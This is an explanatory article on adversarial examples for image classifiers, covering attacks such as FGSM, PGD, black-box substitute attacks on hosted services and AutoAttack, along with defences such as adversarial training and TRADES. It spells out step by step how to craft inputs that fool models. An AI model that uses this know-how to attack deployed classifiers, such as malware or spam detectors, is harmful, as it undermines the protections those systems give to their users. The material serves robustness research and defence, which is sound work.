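# Adversarial training and robust distillation as defences, and the cost of retraining deployed models

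## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a stop sign. The picture looks the same to a person, but an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it a yield sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list other systems that people might want to fool this way, including malware detectors, spam filters and ad blockers. They doubt that many attackers have a financial motive to confuse self-driving cars, although papers often cite that case.

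Much of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one, using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, equals −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each number feeding into it increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to change them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead, using the gradient with respect to the pixels to make the loss rise.

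### Discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich.

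Random noise lowered accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, but the model still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, a property known as transferability. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built against one MNIST model on other models, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Many examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the flaw could not be an accident of one training run.

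Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to these examples because they are too close to linear. In a linear model with many inputs, tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. One early guess had been that deep networks are so non-linear that they behave erratically on inputs close to their training data.

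For example, a linear classifier might tell handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results; a positive total means "7" and a negative total means "3". Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05, and an image of a 7 scores +4, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% that it is a 7.

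The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the total shift is

ε × (sum of the absolute weights) = ε × 784 × 0.05 = ε × 39.2

With ε = 0.25, the score drops by 9.8, from +4 to −5.8, and the classifier gives a probability of 99.7% that the image is a 3. Any ε above about 0.10 would flip the answer. (This calculation does not account for pixel values being limited to the range 0 to 1.) If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights all of size 0.05 the score would typically move by about 0.35.

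The shift also grows with the number of inputs, while the change to any one pixel stays at ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At the same average weight, a shift of 9.8 would need an ε of 0.0013, which is less than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a real linear classifier for MNIST 3s and 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

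The near-linearity explanation is less certain for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the direction of Goodfellow's attack than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption of near-linearity behind the attack. The attack still works on deep networks, so near-linearity is a useful guide for building attacks, but it may not be the reason they succeed.

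### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Testing a claim of robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, usually the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

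The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers measure it with a norm, a mathematical measure of size. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two most common choices are:

- the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), which is the overall length of the change. The attacker may spend the budget on large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

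*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, adopted budgets that were already common in the literature. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change one value by up to half its full range, or every value by a little over two levels.

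Researchers use these budgets for convenience. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model highly limited because real attackers need not keep their changes small. A malware author, for example, only has to keep the program working. Carlini and colleagues still defend the threat model because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

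Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and typically sends it inputs and observes the outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a network hosted online by the company MetaMind, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network on the labelled images. They then computed adversarial examples against the substitute, whose weights they had, and sent them to MetaMind. The hosted network misclassified 84.24% of them. The same approach produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on models hosted by Amazon and Google.

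Because examples transfer in this way, keeping the weights secret is weak protection. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear calculation to any network whose gradient the attacker can compute:

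x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. This changes every pixel by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

Against a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. In a deep network, the slopes can change along the way, so one large step may miss it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, while a method that took many small steps, aimed at the class the network rated least likely, caused errors more than 99% of the time.

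Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this many-step kind. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
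2. Compute the gradient at the current point, and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so it can take any value from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 109 to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

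Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also ran PGD during training, so that the attack raises the loss and the weight updates lower it.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Papers normally report both.

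Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and in practice it is infeasible for large models. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

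This gave authors of new defences a lot of room to overestimate their own work, often without meaning to. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
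- the same method with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published models that had no random component. All but one had a lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

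RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models on public leaderboards. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because these defences are hard to test in a standard way. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it includes no undefended models for comparison. Readers therefore cannot tell from the leaderboard alone how much a defence reduces clean accuracy.

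Even an AutoAttack score should be reported with its settings. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. These settings are adequate for comparing models within one paper, but the scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

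Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong because it hides or flattens the gradient, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. If a network multiplies all its logits by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but the softmax probability of the top class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.48% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack but had 0% accuracy when the attack used the logit-ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.

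In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at a single machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially within the original papers' threat models. Some of the defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran this step as normal but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. For defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

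They also published a list of warning signs. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random search finds examples that gradient attacks missed. It is also likely if a larger budget does not help the attacker, or if an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients.

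The better test is an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. Existing attacks are not enough because they were tuned on earlier defences. But adaptive testing is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the researchers who proposed them had run adaptive tests on nearly all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

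One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values survive, which destroys the useful information in the gradient. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, largely because Square Attack succeeded where the gradient-based attacks had failed. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.40%. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

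Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, only two did not depend on masked gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training.

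## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. At each step, the attack changes a small batch of training images so that the network, with its current weights, tends to misclassify them. Training then adjusts the weights toward classifying the changed images correctly. The attack has to run again at every step because each weight update changes which images fool the network.

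### From a mixed loss to a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their search for each adversarial example was too slow for large experiments. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the images afresh at every step. They minimised the average of two losses:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

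The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the same image, with the same correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training lowered the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

Training on random noise did not work as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with every pixel shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear calculation above, so they rarely produce an input that is hard to classify.

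The equal weighting of the two terms was a first guess that worked well enough, and no theory showed that the resulting network would be robust. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, started instead from a definition of what a robust network should achieve:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for each image xᵢ, the allowed change δᵢ that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that make the sum of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues had described their method in similar terms and worked out the case of logistic regression. Huang and colleagues extended the idea to other losses and norms. They also dropped the loss term for clean images, so every image in a training batch was attacked.

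To train a network this way, they had to solve the inner problem quickly, and they did so by linearising it. Near the original image, they treated the network's output as a linear function of the pixels, which gives the best change directly from one gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget the answer is FGSM. For an ℓ2 budget, which Huang and colleagues used in training, it is a step of length ε along the gradient itself:

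δ = ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Adversarial training also requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. To compute it, it is enough to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take the gradient of the loss there in the usual way, even though changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Suppose that only two perturbations are possible, A and B, and that with the current weights the loss is 2.0 under A and 1.5 under B. A very small change to the weights cannot raise the loss under B above the loss under A, so the worst-case loss changes exactly as the loss under A does. Huang and colleagues proved that this method works for almost all values of the weights, provided that the worst-case loss changes at a bounded rate.

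They compared their method with ordinary training and with the mixed loss. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of their attacks. For each wrong class, this attack uses the linear approximation to estimate the smallest change that would make the network output that class. It then takes the smallest of these and scales it to the full budget. With ten classes, it takes about ten times as much computation as the attack they used in training.

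| Training method | MNIST, network with two hidden layers (ℓ2 budget 1.5) | MNIST, convolutional network (ℓ2 budget 1.5) | CIFAR-10 (ℓ2 budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 50.1% | 41.0% |
| Mixed loss | 83.6% | 90.4% | 73.4% |
| Min-max | 86.2% | 96.3% | 75.0% |

These attacks were weak by later standards, since each took a single step based on a linear approximation. One of the CIFAR-10 results also suggests that they missed many adversarial examples. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch, is not a defence, but it raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, almost as much as min-max training did. The networks in the first MNIST column also differ in size, with 100 units in each hidden layer of the ordinary one and 500 in the two adversarially trained ones. The comparison between the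 two adversarial methods is fairer, and the gap between them is small except on the convolutional network.

### Which weights does the training shrink?

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which Huang and colleagues derived for any norm. Take the classifier of 3s and 7s from the previous section. Let s be its score for an image, and let y be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3, so that y·s is positive when the answer is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)). The worst ℓ∞ attack lowers y·s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

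log(1 + exp(−(y·s − ε · Σ|wᵢ|)))

In the earlier example, the worst attack with ε = 0.25 lowered the score of an image of a 7 from +4 to −5.8. This raised the loss from about 0.02 to about 5.8.

Training on the worst-case loss changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to

y·xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ)

multiplied by a factor that is near 1 for images the classifier gets badly wrong under attack, and near 0 for images it still gets right with confidence. The first part, y·xᵢ, is the same as in ordinary training. It raises the weights of pixels that are bright in 7s and lowers the weights of pixels that are bright in 3s. The second part pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, ε, whatever the size of the weight.

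Suppose pixel A has an average brightness of 0.8 in 7s and 0.1 in 3s, pixel B averages 0.3 and 0.2, and both have positive weights. If there are equal numbers of each digit and the factor is the same for every image, the average pull of the data is (0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for A and (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05 for B. Subtracting ε = 0.25 leaves +0.10 for A and −0.20 for B, so A's weight keeps growing while B's shrinks to zero and stays there.

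Ordinary training would use pixel B because it carries a little information about the digit. But an attacker who can move each pixel by 0.25 can darken it in 7s and brighten it in 3s, which closes a gap of up to 0.5 between the two classes. Adversarial training therefore keeps weight only on pixels with a larger gap. If it left 60 weights of size 0.2 and set the rest to zero, the absolute weights would add up to 12, and the same attack would move the score by 3 instead of 9.8. A 7 that still scored +4 before the attack would drop to +1, and the classifier would get it right.

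Adversarial training resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss. But adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident even under attack, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on MNIST, but an ℓ1 weight decay of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

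The penalty also depends on the norm. Against an ℓ2 attacker, it is ε times the length of the weight vector, √(Σwᵢ²). This pushes each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so large weights shrink most and small ones rarely reach zero.

For logistic regression, Huang and colleagues also proved that the min-max problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For deep networks, the problem is not convex and the inner maximum has no exact formula, so the result depends on how good the attack is.

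### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet, using the image classifier Inception v3. Their recipe for each training step was:

1. Take a minibatch of 32 training images.
2. Use the current weights to compute adversarial versions of 16 of them, and replace the originals with these.
3. Update the weights using the loss

(sum of the 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of the 16 adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

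The adversarial half thus contributed about 23% of the total weight. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for training at this scale and found it important to mix clean and adversarial images in each batch. They used only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates. This let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network and did not noticeably reduce robustness.

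They also varied the size of the attack, ε, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. For each image, they drew a new ε from a bell curve cut off to keep values between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

FGSM turned out to be a poor attack to train on. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16, even though an attack should not make images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is simple and predictable, so the network can learn to identify the label from it. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had the same flaw, but it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed earlier.

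To avoid label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues switched to a one-step attack that does not use the correct label. It takes a step of size ε towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Training with this attack raised accuracy under the same attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%.

But the network had learned to resist only one-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack in many small steps with the same total budget, accuracy was 0.7% for the ordinary network and 1.5% for the adversarially trained one. Under another iterative attack, which moved away from the correct class, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (23.2% against 25.9%). They also tried training with iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust. They suspected that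 this method might need much larger networks.

### Why one-step training masks gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed why the one-step results had looked so good. A network can reach a low loss under a one-step attack in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, and the one-step attack produces weak examples even though strong ones exist within the budget. Training can lead to either outcome because the training loss is low in both cases.

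They found the second kind of solution in the ImageNet model of Kurakin and colleagues. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but they no longer showed which way the loss would rise over the full distance ε.

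A small change to the attack exposed this. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, to get away from the sharply curved region around the image. They then computed the gradient and used the remaining ε/2 for a normal one-step attack. The trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps caused fewer errors (58.3%), even though this one used only one gradient. The gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples in this network.

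Transferred attacks pointed to the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 36.3% on one-step examples computed on an undefended network, Inception v4, but 26.6% on examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. A higher error rate on transferred examples is one of the warning signs of gradient masking listed earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues attributed the problem to the fact that the weights being trained also determine the attack. In their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks with fixed weights, so the network in training cannot weaken them. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and replaces half of the images with one-step adversarial examples generated from it.

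This helped against black-box attacks. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%. The error rate on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The model came first of 70 in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defending against black-box attacks. It was no more robust than the earlier models against white-box attacks that were iterative or used the random first step.

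Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the network correctly classified more than 90% of examples made with that attack but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. One-step training can also fail abruptly partway through, which later researchers called catastrophic overfitting.

### PGD in the inner loop

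Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective but replaced the one-step attack with PGD. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and computes a new gradient after each small step, so a loss that curves sharply near the image is not enough to make it fail. They argued that the min-max objective gives a guarantee, because no allowed attack can succeed if the loss is small for every allowed change. PGD gives no proof that it has found the largest loss, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that PGD comes close to it.

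The inputs to the full training algorithm are the labelled training images, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of attack steps K and a learning rate η.

1. Set the weights θ to random values.
2. Draw a minibatch of m images xᵢ with labels yᵢ.
3. For each image, choose a random starting change δᵢ with no entry larger than ε.
4. Keeping θ fixed, run K steps of PGD from that start, each of size α, to raise the loss L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ). After each step, also cut the pixels of xᵢ + δᵢ back to valid values.
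5. Keeping the δᵢ fixed, compute the average loss on the attacked images, (1/m) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), and its gradient with respect to θ.
6. Replace θ with θ − η times this gradient.
7. Go back to step 2 with the next minibatch, and stop when the loss under attack no longer falls.

Each weight update therefore needs K extra gradient computations, which greatly increases the compute needed for training. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image, because the attack picks a new start each time the image comes up. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still describe the min-max problem as the common formulation and PGD as a representative way to solve its inner part.

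For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attack with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Accuracy fell under the stronger 20-step attack but did not collapse as it had in the ImageNet experiments. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

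On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. MNIST is an unusually easy test, though, because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to one or the other makes a model about as robust without adversarial training.

Mądry and colleagues succeeded in training networks against an iterative attack, where Kurakin and colleagues had not. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller problem than ImageNet, and the size of the network probably mattered too. A robust network has to give the same answer for every altered version of an image that the attacker can produce, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although they had learned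 to classify images under ordinary training. As the networks were made larger, the loss under attack fell. The main CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times as wide as the standard design. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar trend on ImageNet, where larger networks gained more from one-step adversarial training.

### Does the algorithm solve the problem it sets out to solve?

Steps 5 and 6 rely on Huang and colleagues' proof that the gradient may be taken at the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justified the same rule with Danskin's theorem, an older result in optimisation, but acknowledged that its conditions do not hold exactly. The loss of a typical network has kinks where its gradient jumps, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading if PGD stops well short of the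 maximum, and in practice people usually do stop it early. Mądry and colleagues relied on the evidence that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

Even when the attack finds the worst perturbation, the weight update can still raise the worst-case loss. In the example with perturbations A and B, the rule works because A is strictly worse than B. If the two are tied, an update that lowers the loss under A may raise it under B, which raises the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which following the gradient at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate. They proposed a corrected update direction, which made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But the standard method still gave better results on networks with the usual non-smooth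 activation functions and batch normalisation, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

Another objection is that maximising the cross-entropy, as PGD does, doesn't always produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11 and each of nine other classes with about 0.099. The answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. This answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.7. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy would return the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

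*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) made this argument and concluded that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which is sound because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor). The attacker instead tries to raise the logit of a wrong class above that of the correct one, running a separate attack for each wrong class and keeping the best result. On CIFAR-10, correcting this flaw in the standard objective avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images as training continues, but the method reached only about the same robustness as standard adversarial training.

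### TRADES

The standard algorithm trains only on attacked images and has no setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced such a setting in a method they called TRADES. They began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

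The natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between classes.

Reducing a classifier's errors on natural inputs can increase its errors under attack. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a line divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change the answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the points, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

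The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) denotes the network's class probabilities for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second term, D measures how much these probabilities differ between the clean and attacked images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a standard measure for D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping the probabilities stable.

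The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it. If the network misclassifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the standard algorithm trains it to classify the attacked version as a cat. The second term only trains it to give the same output for both versions, and the first term corrects the error.

TRADES changes three steps of the algorithm above. In step 3, the attack starts from the original image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because D and its gradient are both zero at the original image. In step 4, the attack follows the gradient of D instead of the gradient of the loss. In step 5, the loss is the two-term sum.

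On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network with different values of 1/λ and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness came from raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1, which added 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six more points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another five.

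With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, which gives a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%. In the same comparison, the model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under attack. TRADES with 1/λ = 1 was slightly ahead of that model on both measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the 56.6% only to 56.4%, so the result did not depend on stopping the attack early. However, running more steps of the same attack is a limited check, and these tests came before AutoAttack.

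## Do adversarial examples help as extra training data?

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, treating them as the worst case a network must withstand. Attacked images can also serve as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images, such as crops and mirror images, to a training set. Augmentation usually aims to raise accuracy on ordinary test images, and attacked images can do this without making the network robust.

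### Why the attack has to run again at every step

One shortcut is to attack the training images once, add the results to the dataset and train as usual. Pixel B in the classifier of 3s and 7s shows the problem with this. While its weight is positive, an attacker with ε = 0.25 shifts its average from 0.3 to 0.05 in 7s and from 0.2 to 0.45 in 3s.

If these images stay fixed, the average pull on the weight is (0.05 − 0.45)/2 = −0.20. The pull stays negative even after the weight passes zero, so the weight keeps growing in size in the negative direction. The classifier is then vulnerable again, this time to an attacker who brightens the pixel in 7s and darkens it in 3s. Adding an equal number of clean images weakens the pull to −0.075 but does not reverse it. When the attack runs again at every step, it changes direction as soon as the weight changes sign, so the weight stays near zero.

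Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, provide a partial test with deep networks. They compared one-step training on the current network with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its attacked images from fixed networks. The test is partial because ensemble training still makes some of its images on the current network. Ensemble training had lower accuracy under white-box PGD on all four datasets, for example 43.5% against 49.5% on CIFAR-10. Under transferred attacks, the two methods' accuracies were within about two points of each other.

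### AdvProp: attacked images for clean accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed to raise clean accuracy on ImageNet. They used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.7% clean accuracy with normal training but 78.2% when they trained it on attacked images alone. They generated those images using five-step PGD with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

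They suspected that clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network, so training on one kind prepares it poorly for the other. As a first check, they trained on attacked images for 175 epochs (passes through the training set) and then switched to clean ones. This brought B3 back to within 0.2 points of normal training and raised B7 to 0.3 points above it.

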